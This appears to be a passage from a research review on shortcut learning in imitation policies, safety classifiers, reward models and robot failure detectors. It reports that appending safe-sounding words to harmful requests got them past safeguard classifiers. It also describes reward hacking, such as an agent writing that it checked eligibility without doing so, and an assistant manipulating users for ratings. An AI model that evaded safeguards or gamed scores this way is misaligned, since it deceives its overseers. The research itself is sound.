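The hospital model only made predictions, but a robot's policy also acts, and its actions change what it observes next. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the recorded braking from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. On the road, it brakes only when the light is already on. A network with the dashboard masked has to base its braking on the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

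The experiments used two standard control tasks and three Atari games. Some policies saw the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. Others saw random noise or the ordinary game image instead. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies that didn't see the previous action earned rewards approaching the expert's. Those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action made better predictions on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

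De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment, run in the video game GTA V, that showed the same pattern. A network given the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is more reliable.

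Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs the expert relied on. They train one network with randomly chosen inputs switched off, which in effect produces a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. To choose among the subsets, they either ask the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most, or run the policies and fit a regression of total reward on the inputs used. On the two control tasks, running the policies closed most of the gap within tens of episodes and identified the correct inputs. Asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games. The method also works less well if a single input mixes causes with irrelevant features, as raw images do.

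Choosing inputs by total reward can make a system less safe. If a robot earns reward only for delivering cups, this procedure could well discard an input that shows where people are standing. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses neither rewards nor expert queries. It varies the system's starting state and uses the results to mask confusing inputs, though its experiments cover only two simple simulated tasks.

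The previous action can cause trouble even when it isn't an input, because a policy can often infer it from two successive observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. If an expert waits at a red light and then drives off, a policy that always repeats the last action matches the expert at every moment except when the expert sets off, yet it would never move if it were driving the car itself.

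One test for copying measured how well a separate network could predict a policy's next action from its previous nine, without any observations. In all six simulated tasks, the imitating policy was easier to predict than the expert. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. A two-legged walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended, and some cheetahs never started running. In five of the six tasks, policies that saw two frames still earned more reward than policies that saw one, so the extra information was useful despite the copying.

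Wen and colleagues then trained the policy against an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. The adversary also receives the current action, so the features only need to exclude information about the previous action that the current action doesn't provide. For the hopping robot, this raised the reward from 293 to 683, while the error in predicting the expert's actions rose about tenfold. A developer choosing between the two policies by test error would have picked the worse one. The full method, which also limits how much information the features can carry, reached a reward of 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The improvement was not significant when the policy worked from camera images.

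These are all failures of policies, but reward models are more like failure detectors, since they learn to score behaviour from people's comparisons of whole episodes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study of three robot tasks in which reward models relied on the wrong features even when trained on many comparisons.

### Keyword shortcuts in language-model safeguards

Models can learn shortcuts even when their training labels mark harm directly. Safeguard models, which classify requests to a language model as harmful or safe, are trained on such labels. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that they rely partly on individual words. In the training data of one such model, WildGuard, safe requests are typically questions and harmful ones are typically commands. The five items most strongly linked to the safe label are the question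 mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can".

In one test, two safeguards received lists of words associated with harmful requests, in no meaningful order. The safeguards generally rejected longer lists more often, and they rejected these lists more often than lists of random words. This is only moderate evidence of a shortcut, because a cautious person might also be wary of a string of threatening words. A better test added safe-sounding words to the end of 683 harmful requests, leaving the requests intact. The number wrongly accepted rose with the number of added words, reaching 135 for the model NemoGuard but only 20 for WildGuard.

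The study also compared six safeguards on six benchmarks. WildGuard's precision, the share of its rejections that were correct, was 98.4 percent on a benchmark whose safe requests had a similar mix of keywords to WildGuard's training data. On ORBench it was 39.9 percent. Keywords can't fully explain the difference, since ORBench was designed to provoke needless refusals.

Tasawong and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut's effect from the scores. They shuffled the words of each request to destroy its meaning, scored the shuffled version, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. At full strength, correcting for harmful-sounding words raised average precision from 69.2 to 75.0 percent, but the share of harmful requests caught fell from 93.6 to 86.3 percent because the keywords had also been producing some of the correct answers.

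How much a model relies on a shortcut depends on the shortcut and on the model. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two small language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and put a chosen share of the negative reviews in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. With 99 percent of the examples altered this way, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on unaltered text fell from 93.2 to 49.0 percent, about chance, and that of Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8 to 60.2 percent. When the cue was instead a speaker's name at the start of the text, Gemma still scored 84.2 percent. A simple classifier could easily read the name from Gemma's internal states, so a feature can be present inside a model without dominating its answers.

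Singh proposes identifying harmful shortcuts by how closely a model's internal direction for the shortcut aligns with its direction for the task. In a separate comparison with capitals, training that penalised this alignment improved Llama's accuracy on unaltered text from 69.6 to 79.6 percent. But the measure can miss shortcuts. When the shortcut was the speaker's name, Llama's alignment was almost zero, but its accuracy was about 30 points lower without the name than with it.

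### Waiting mistaken for progress

Of these experiments, the most relevant to task progress is in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026), which studies vision-language-action models with a memory of earlier camera images. In one simulated task, the robot has to pick up and place a cube up to five times and then press a button. The scene looks much the same before each pick, so the robot has to remember how many picks it has done. The main model keeps 32 images, spread evenly over the episode so far, and marks each with its time step.

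Zhang and An made the robot stop twice for five seconds. Nothing in the scene changed, but successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 episodes. In a second task, carrying a cube back and forth, they fell from 44 to 10. Nearly all the failures came from the robot pressing the button too early. In the cube-picking task, all 16 episodes that required a single pick still succeeded, and all 34 that required more than one failed.

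The pause might have disturbed the robot in some other way, so a control experiment repeated it while keeping the images from the pause out of memory and stopping the memory's clock. Success returned to within three episodes of the original level. Another experiment left out the pauses and changed only the time stamps. When the stamps ran 1.5 times too fast, success in the cube-picking task fell to 18, and every failure was an early press. When they ran at half speed, the robot made extra picks. A much longer pause also made the robot stop sooner, so it was responding to the length of the pause and not just counting each pause as another pick.

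This is easy to learn from the demonstrations because they proceed at a steady pace with almost no idle time. The time step alone correctly predicts the number of completed repetitions 89 percent of the time in the first task and 80 percent in the second. Even a model trained without time stamps fell to 21 and 14 successes on the two tasks when the robot was paused, because images of the robot standing still took up places in the model's memory.

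The effect was small in one of two models from other developers that also keep a record of every step. That model succeeded in all 50 cube-picking episodes when the pauses were hidden from its memory and in 47 when they were not. The other model fell from 50 successes without pauses to 7 with them. All the experiments took place in simulation with scripted interruptions, so they don't show how often real robots make this mistake.

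### When more varied data helps

More data of the same kind often leaves a shortcut in place. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a can of cola, a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues attribute this to each laboratory filming its own tasks in its own setting, which lets a policy recognise the setting and ignore the instruction.

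They express the problem with information theory. Let u be something that matters for the task, such as the target object, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera position. Their measure of the link between the two is

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other and H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. For two equally large collections with no objects or camera positions in common, this equals 4/(C + 4), where C adds up the entropies of u and v within both collections. With one object and one camera position in each, C is 0 and the link is 1. With eight equally common objects and eight equally common positions in each, C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25.

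Variety within each collection thus weakens the link by this measure. But the mutual information I stays at exactly one bit, because every camera position still identifies which collection an episode came from. I falls to zero if both collections contain the same objects and camera positions in the same proportions.

Xing and colleagues showed with a real robot arm that a little overlap in the training data can help a lot. They trained a policy on two objects, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. The policy succeeded 20 percent of the time and often went for the wrong object. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, it succeeded 75 percent of the time and stopped going for the wrong object. Computer-generated views from the other camera position also raised success, to 55 percent.

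Other kinds of variety made things worse. In simulation, success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero when the number of camera positions increased from two to ten but each task had its own position, because the camera position then identified the exact task. Breaking the link between camera and task helped.

Even data designed to break a link can fail to help. Zhang and An added pauses to the training demonstrations to teach the model that time can pass without progress. In the cube-picking task, pauses no longer lowered the retrained model's performance, but only because it had become worse at counting even when there were no pauses. In the other task, it handled pauses no better than a model retrained on demonstrations without them. Changing the memory worked better. When the robot returned to an earlier position and nothing else had changed, they collapsed that stretch into a single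 image. This recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining, but it relied on exact information from the simulator and sometimes treated a real repetition as idle time.

Sometimes the shortcut is the best possible solution to the training problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller in which part of the training target also appears in the input. The network can reproduce that part perfectly by copying it, and no amount of data will train it to stop. Similarly, adding thousands of unsafe successes to the training data of a failure detector that relies on progress would not correct it, since each would be labeled "success". For a detector trained on violations, recordings with danger at every stage of the task could help in the same way the third object did.

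### From these models to hazard detectors

These experiments make it plausible that a hazard detector would use task progress if progress predicted its labels, but they don't show that any particular detector does. Zhang and An come closest, but their robot used time to judge progress, and a hazard detector would also have to use progress to judge danger. Their results for different memory designs, like Singh's for different cues, suggest that a model may not use every feature that would help it.

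A policy that copies its last action soon reaches situations that the expert never recorded, where the shortcut visibly fails. But a detector that only monitors the robot doesn't change what the robot does until someone responds to its alarm. A progress shortcut could therefore keep working on ordinary test episodes as long as harm is rare near the end of a task, and go unnoticed until a robot did something dangerous just before finishing.

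Finding out whether a detector's score depends on time takes an experiment on the detector itself, such as pausing the robot in a safe position and comparing the scores with and without the pause in the detector's input. Comparing the detector with a clock is easier, but *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a clock performing as well as a detector doesn't show how the detector works.

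## Experiments comparing labels on results with labels on steps in mathematics

Mathematics allows a direct comparison of outcome labels and step labels, because a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of the working. In one word problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? One language model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrongly wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

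Outcome supervision trains a model on a single label for this solution, "right answer". Process supervision trains it on a label for each step, so the first line is marked correct and the second wrong. The solution is the mathematical counterpart of an unsafe success, because it reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives this example, which came from a model trained on final answers.

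### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They trained one version of their language model to imitate complete written solutions. They gave another version five worked examples, had it write its own solutions, and trained it on those that ended with the right number. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers picked the answer either by majority vote or with a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. An outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers, and a process reward model learns from labels on steps.

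People then checked the working in 200 correctly answered problems for each system. The last column shows how often they found at least one wrong step.

| Language model trained on | Answer chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
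| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two systems score almost equally on final answers, but the one trained on final answers reached them by faulty working nearly twice as often. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rate of faulty working was 7.9 percent for that system and 4.8 percent for the other when both raters had to see a mistake, and 31.7 and 18.0 percent when one rater was enough.

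The two kinds of reward model differed much less, at 4.4 and 3.5 percent. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85 percent) than with the final-answer labels it had trained on (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the network than working out the answer itself. They warn that this agreement may not hold in other domains, because wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers. The comparison was also imperfect, because the process reward model started from the outcome model's weights and then trained on only 1,560 solutions labelled by people.

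In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MATH, a harder collection of problems, and process supervision did significantly better. Their process-supervised model solved 78 percent of a representative sample of the problems. They also released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human step labels that many later experiments use. Step labels may have helped more here than on GSM8K because the solutions are longer. That would fit the theory that a final result carries less information about steps further from the end.

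### Making step labels by restarting

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed making them from final answers. The method cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it N times. A program compares each final answer with the known one. If k of the N answers are right, the step's soft label is k/N. Its hard label is 1 if any answer is right, and 0 otherwise. Repeating this at every step labels the whole solution without anyone reading the working.

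Wang and colleagues define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer, so a good step need not be correct. If we cut Tyrion's solution after its second line, almost every continuation will give 12 as the answer because that number is already written. The claim that there are two days in a day would therefore get a label close to 1.

Correct steps can get low labels for the opposite reason. Suppose the model that finishes the solutions gets each remaining step right 90 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake of its own. A correct step with ten steps to go has an average soft label of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, while a correct step with one step to go has 0.90. Now suppose an early step is wrong, but the mistake is so obvious that half the continuations fix it and reach the right answer. This wrong step has an average label of 0.50, higher than the correct step with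 ten steps to go.

Hard labels have a related problem. If each continuation succeeds with probability q, the chance that a step gets the label 1 is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.1, this is 34 percent with four continuations, 57 percent with eight and 81 percent with sixteen. The step might be a mistake that one continuation in ten repairs, or a correct step in a problem so hard that only one in ten succeeds. More continuations make the label more accurate for the correct step and less accurate for the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared their hard labels with human labels for 160 steps. With their strongest model and four continuations, 86 percent of the labels matched, but agreement fell with more continuations, apparently because more wrong steps were labeled 1.

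Restart labels are still useful for choosing answers. When reward models picked the best of 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the model trained on restart labels chose a solution with the right answer for 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 40.4 percent for an outcome reward model. Restart labels also beat PRM800K on this task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times as large, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which wrote differently from the models they tested.

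*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the computation that restarting requires. It first trains a model on final answers to estimate the chance of eventually getting the answer right, then marks a step as the first error if that estimate drops sharply there.

### Checking the steps themselves

Picking good answers and finding wrong steps are different skills. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of reward model on three sources of step labels: restarts with eight continuations per step, a large language model's direct judgments of the steps in the same solutions, and human labels from PRM800K.

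| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, picking one of eight | Finding the first wrong step (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last column comes from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. The label sources rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The differences in picking answers are small, though, and a majority vote did better than all three, with 66.2 percent.

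On easy problems, the model trained on restart labels had an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On olympiad problems, however, it scored 19.4, compared with 50.7. It passed only 41 percent of the flawless olympiad solutions, while the model trained on human labels passed 87 percent. One would expect this if correct steps in hard problems often lead to wrong answers. But another model, trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels, had the opposite fault, passing 94 percent of the flawless solutions and finding the first mistake in only 7 percent of the flawed ones.

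ProcessBench also contains 521 solutions that, like Tyrion's, reach the right answer through a wrong step. Averaged over four sets of problems, the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the wrong step in 3.8 percent of these solutions, while a model built on the same network but trained on human labels found it in 38.2 percent. The training sets also differed in size and origin, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model that rarely finds the mistake behind a right answer would be a poor template for a hazard detector.

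Zhang and colleagues found further signs that process reward models had shifted towards judging results rather than steps. Four published models gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions. To counter this, the researchers kept a training solution only if the restart labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60 percent of the data, and training on the rest worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on labels filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5 and found 53.9 percent of the mistakes in solutions with right answers.

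### The theoretical case for outcome labels

The poor results with restart labels could be the fault of the method and not of outcome labels in general. Jia and colleagues make this argument about the wider gap between outcome and process supervision. In their theorem on estimating a new policy's average total from recorded outcomes, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

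H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded episodes and |R| the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the recordings cover the new policy's states and actions, with lower values meaning better coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any state more often than the recordings do.

For example, suppose a robot turns left or right at each of ten junctions. In the recordings it chose at random, while the new policy always turns left. Each left turn appears in half the recordings, so C is 2. A requirement to cover complete routes would be far harder to meet, since only one recording in 1,024 contains ten left turns.

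This example works because the state is just the number of the junction. If the state also included every earlier turn, the tenth left turn after nine others would be as rare as the whole route, and C would be 1,024. A language model writing a solution has the same problem, because its state is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, while discussing a related training method, that the easier coverage condition then essentially becomes the harder one. They note that in robotics a state need not contain the whole history, so their theorem may be more useful for robots than for the mathematical solutions that prompted the debate.

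Tyrion's wrong step doesn't change a total based only on whether the answer is 12, just as a collision that doesn't affect the task doesn't change a total based only on task success.

Jia and colleagues warn against using expected outcomes as step rewards. This warning applies to soft restart labels, and they name *Math-Shepherd* as an example. In the task they construct, the policy that maximises such rewards earns a total at least 1/3 below that of the best policy, where totals range from 0 to 1. *AutoPSV* uses relative changes in a score, which are similar to the advantage that Jia and colleagues recommend, but it uses them to label errors and not as rewards.

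### Stronger results in 2026

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best practical evidence for outcome labels. It trains a model that reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards the whole response if the prediction is right and ignores the step marks. If checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome, the reward should favour careful checking.

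Training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, compared with 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues released. Another version of the small model reached 77.7, while the *AutoPSV* method reached 28.6 with the same network and data, and 45.3 with 197,000 solutions. In a shorter test, training raised the F1 by 13.9 points with written reasoning and by 0.7 points without it. But the small models already scored above 60 before this training, so the outcome labels strengthened a skill that the models had learned elsewhere.

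Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for when this should work. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true step labels, R what the model represents before it starts reasoning, and Z its written reasoning. If the model's prediction of the outcome is wrong with probability e, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the correctness of the steps. On the right, H is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before the reasoning starts (1 bit), the model is wrong 10 percent of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels determine the outcome (0 bits). The reasoning must then add at least 0.53 bits of information about the correctness of the steps.

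In the same formula, let D be whether the cup reached the tray and Y be whether each step contained a violation. If violations are unrelated to delivery, knowing Y leaves the uncertainty about D unchanged. The first and last terms then cancel, so the right side is zero or negative and the formula guarantees nothing. A model could predict deliveries perfectly without checking whether a forearm was struck.

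Two of the experiments show this weakening. On tasks for software agents, where a run can fail because the agent left something out even if no single step was wrong, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. When an older model was trained on mathematics, its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut. A developer who tracked only outcome accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

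By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* derives the advantage mentioned earlier, that step labels require about 6.7 times fewer examples than result labels for chains of 20 steps. But each example needs 20 judgements instead of one, so the total number of judgements is about three times higher, and step labels may not save the labellers any work.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine labels on results with labels on steps. They used a fifth of the human-labelled PRM800K data and many solutions labelled only by outcome. Their model improved results over the process reward model from Zhang and colleagues by an average of 5.6 percent when it guided a search for solutions and 2.1 percent when it provided rewards for training. Their method also makes explicit an assumption, important for safety, about mistakes.

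### Mistakes that later steps can repair

Gan and colleagues estimate two probabilities for each step t. The break probability αₜ is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability βₜ is the chance that it fixes an existing one. If pₜ is the chance that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

pₜ = (1 − αₜ) pₜ₋₁ + βₜ (1 − pₜ₋₁).

Suppose the reasoning so far is valid with probability 0.95, and the next step has a 0.8 probability of breaking valid reasoning and no chance of repairing invalid reasoning. The probability of validity then falls to 0.19. If the following step has a repair probability of 0.7 and a break probability of 0.02, it recovers to 0.75. Such a recovery is reasonable in mathematics, where a solver can cross out a bad line before anyone relies on the answer.

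Nothing the robot does later can undo the blow to the forearm. A software agent may cancel an unauthorised payment or replace a leaked password, but the violation still happened and its label should stay. β should therefore be zero for violations. The second step in the example would then leave the chance of a clean record at 0.19 instead of raising it to 0.75. If a developer kept the repair term and trained on task success, each unsafe success would push the model to treat the violation as harmless or as repaired by later steps.

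Restart labels have the same weakness. If we restart the cup episode eight times from just after the collision and the robot delivers the cup every time, the collision gets a perfect label. A developer could instead count injuries in the continuations, for example by restarting simulated episodes from saved states. That would measure the danger after the collision but not the collision itself.

Mathematics is also unusual because mistakes tend to spoil the result. Uesato and colleagues expect outcome labels to encourage good steps less in other fields, where bad behaviour can improve the result. For instance, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings. They argue that rating each action separately would remove the reward for changing what users later say they want. A violation can also leave the visible result unchanged. Mohammadi (2026) points out in *trajectory-judge*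 that if a support agent refunds the right amount without checking that the customer is eligible, the final reply is the same as after a proper refund, so a judge who reads only the reply can't see the fault.

### When step labels are wrong

The quality of step labels depends on the judgements behind them. Even for primary-school arithmetic with a reference solution available, Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20 percent of their step-label data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous. For software agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so developers estimate it from eventual outcomes. Their step labels may then be outcome labels in another form, with all the problems of restarting.

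*VeriGate* (2026) warns that language models trained directly on a process reward model's step scores can exploit quirks in the scoring without reasoning any better. For example, a support agent might learn to write "I have confirmed that the customer is eligible" before every refund because that sentence raises the score, even if the agent hasn't checked. The agent's written reasoning also may not reflect how the network reached its decision.

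*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces learned step scores with programmed checks where possible. A program could give credit for a refund only if the log contains an earlier eligibility check, and reassuring text would not change the result. But someone has to know in advance which steps matter. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where anyone with the right instruments can measure a finished chip's power use, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise.

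## Audits of failure detectors for dependence on elapsed time and progress

Developers use outcome labels to test failure detectors as well as to train them. In many benchmarks, a successful episode stops at the moment of success, while a failed one continues to a step limit, so a detector can score well just by flagging episodes that run long.

### What SAFE reads and how well it predicts failure

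At each step, *SAFE* takes the final-layer activations of the vision-language-action model that controls the robot, just before the model converts them into movements, and combines them into one vector. A small network with one or two layers, trained on the whole-episode labels described earlier, computes a failure score from the vectors so far.

The main tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks with 50 episodes each. The training data excluded three randomly chosen tasks, to test whether the detector works on unfamiliar ones. Averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulator, the two versions of *SAFE* reached AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.77 and 0.78 on unfamiliar ones. The best alternative on unfamiliar tasks, which measures how close the activations are to stored examples of success and failure, reached 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unfamiliar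 ones. Training a network therefore helped mostly on unfamiliar tasks. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, no method got above 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks.

LIBERO ends an episode as soon as the robot finishes the task. *SAFE* acknowledges in its appendix that a detector that only counted steps would therefore separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* scores detectors on each episode only up to the length of the shortest episode of the same task.

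The other simulator and the real robot didn't need this correction because, on both, all episodes of a task ran for the same time whether or not the robot succeeded. In two successful real-robot episodes illustrated in the paper, the failure score stopped rising once the task was complete. A good failure detector should behave this way, but a detector that measured only progress would too.

### Why elapsed time predicts failure

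In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of episode length on LIBERO-Spatial, ten simulated tasks in which a robot puts a bowl on a plate. They counted replanning steps, the points at which the robot model chooses its next eight actions. Successful episodes took a median of 13 steps and failed ones took 28. The number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

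Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of 13-step successes and 28-step failures, and copies each episode's label to all its steps. Then 28 of every 41 steps carry the failure label. Through step 13, half of the steps at each point in the episode carry this label, and after that all of them do. A detector that received only the step number would therefore learn to give a score of 0.5 through step 13 and 1 afterward.

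Equal numbers of successes and failures can be realistic even though only 14 of the 500 episodes in the study failed, because developers often correct for such an imbalance. *SAFE* weights successes and failures by the inverse of their frequency, which has much the same effect. The pattern stays in the training data unless the developer shortens the training episodes as well as the test episodes.

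Even a detector that has learned nothing can benefit from the length difference if it scores each episode by its highest score at any step. If the detector outputs random numbers, each of the 41 steps in a pair is equally likely to have the highest one, so the failed episode contains it with probability 28/41, giving an AUROC of 0.68. If the detector instead adds up positive scores over time, as one version of *SAFE* does, giving every step the same score separates the episodes perfectly.

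The four detectors in the LIBERO-Spatial study measure how much the robot's planned actions change when something else changes. The table shows their AUROC on complete episodes and on the first five steps, which every episode reached.

| What the detector measures | Complete episodes | First five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between plans for reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement between plans for slightly altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
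| Disagreement between plans after adding noise to the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Inconsistency between successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |

All the results for the first five steps are statistically compatible with guessing. But the researchers acknowledge that with only 14 failures, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to predict them, so they ran another 500 episodes with a distracting mug in the scene, and 51 failed. The step count still had an AUROC of 0.999. Over the first five steps, disagreement between reworded instructions reached 0.600, with a 95 percent interval from 0.51 to 0.68, while the other three detectors stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. There was some early warning of failure, but far less than the scores for complete episodes suggested. Likewise, an early-exposure control in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) cut a progress monitor's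 AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

### Running a clock through a detector's own pipeline

A different group, led by Zoe Li, built *EgoOddball* to find out how much of a published detector's accuracy could be matched using elapsed time alone. They replace the detector with an elapsed-time baseline, which receives no images, robot positions or actions and whose score is the number of steps so far. Everything else stays the same, including the calibration episodes, the rule for setting the alarm threshold and the measure of accuracy.

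In one real-robot task, which involved pushing a chair, the original detectors used a threshold chosen so that about 95 percent of successful calibration episodes would stay below it. The same rule gave the elapsed-time baseline a threshold of 22.2 steps. Because the released scores came at every fourth step, the alarm sounded at step 24. The ten successful test episodes lasted 12 to 24 steps, and the ten failures lasted 40 to 84. The baseline caught all ten failures and raised two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

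The audit also derives the highest balanced accuracy that any rule based only on the step number can reach. Such a rule sounds its alarm at some fixed step τ in every episode that lasts longer than τ. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful episodes that have ended by then, and F_F(τ) the share of failed ones. The rule correctly passes a share F_S(τ) of the successes and catches a share 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures. Averaging the two and choosing the best τ gives

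½(1 + D⁺), where D⁺ = max over τ of [F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)].

For example, in a sorting task, 52 percent of failures and no successes ran to the step limit. An alarm that goes off just before the limit flags those failures and no successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.76. If successes and failures have the same distribution of lengths, D⁺ is 0 and the maximum balanced accuracy is 0.5.

A developer can calculate this maximum before running any detector, since it needs only the lengths and outcomes of the episodes. Li and colleagues calculated it for 25 released datasets from three projects and found that it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, many or all successful episodes also ran to the step limit. Some of the datasets may share episodes, so the 25 results shouldn't be treated as independent. Faster robots won't solve the problem, because the maximum can't fall if successes get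 shorter while failures stay the same length.

The most detailed comparison concerns FIPER, a 2025 detector that combines how unusual the robot's camera images are with how much its possible next actions vary. Besides balanced accuracy, the FIPER paper reports time-weighted accuracy, in which the credit for catching a failure falls from full for an alarm at the first step to none for one at the step limit.

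| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Balanced accuracy: elapsed time | Time-weighted accuracy: FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy: elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The baseline equals or beats FIPER in balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, although Pretzel and PushChair have only 20 test episodes each. The baseline's largest lead is on PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position and every failed episode runs to the limit of 38 steps. On this task, FIPER caught 98 percent of the failures, almost as many as the baseline, but it raised an alarm in 56 percent of the successes, compared with 6 percent for the baseline.

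A large difference in length doesn't guarantee a good score for the baseline. In Stacking, the best possible alarm time would have given a balanced accuracy of 0.99, but the threshold set from the calibration episodes was so late that the baseline never raised an alarm.

The results were similar for Sentinel, an earlier project with several detectors. In its main setting, each detector adds up its scores over time, so the total tends to grow with the length of the episode whatever the robot does. The elapsed-time baseline reached a balanced accuracy between 0.89 and 1.00 in the datasets that allowed a comparison. No variant of Sentinel's main detector clearly beat this baseline in any of those datasets, and neither did the vision-language models that judged the robot's camera images. On the real chair task, GPT-4o scored 0.95 against the baseline's 0.90, but with 20 episodes that difference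 could easily be chance.

### Changing only the termination rule

If the elapsed-time baseline scores well because of the termination rule, which decides when recording stops, then changing the rule should lower its score. Li and colleagues first tested this on 480 simulated episodes that all ran for the same number of steps, whether or not the robot succeeded. The baseline never raised an alarm, so its balanced accuracy was 0.5. They then cut each successful episode at the moment of success. The baseline detected every failure and raised false alarms in 11 percent of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

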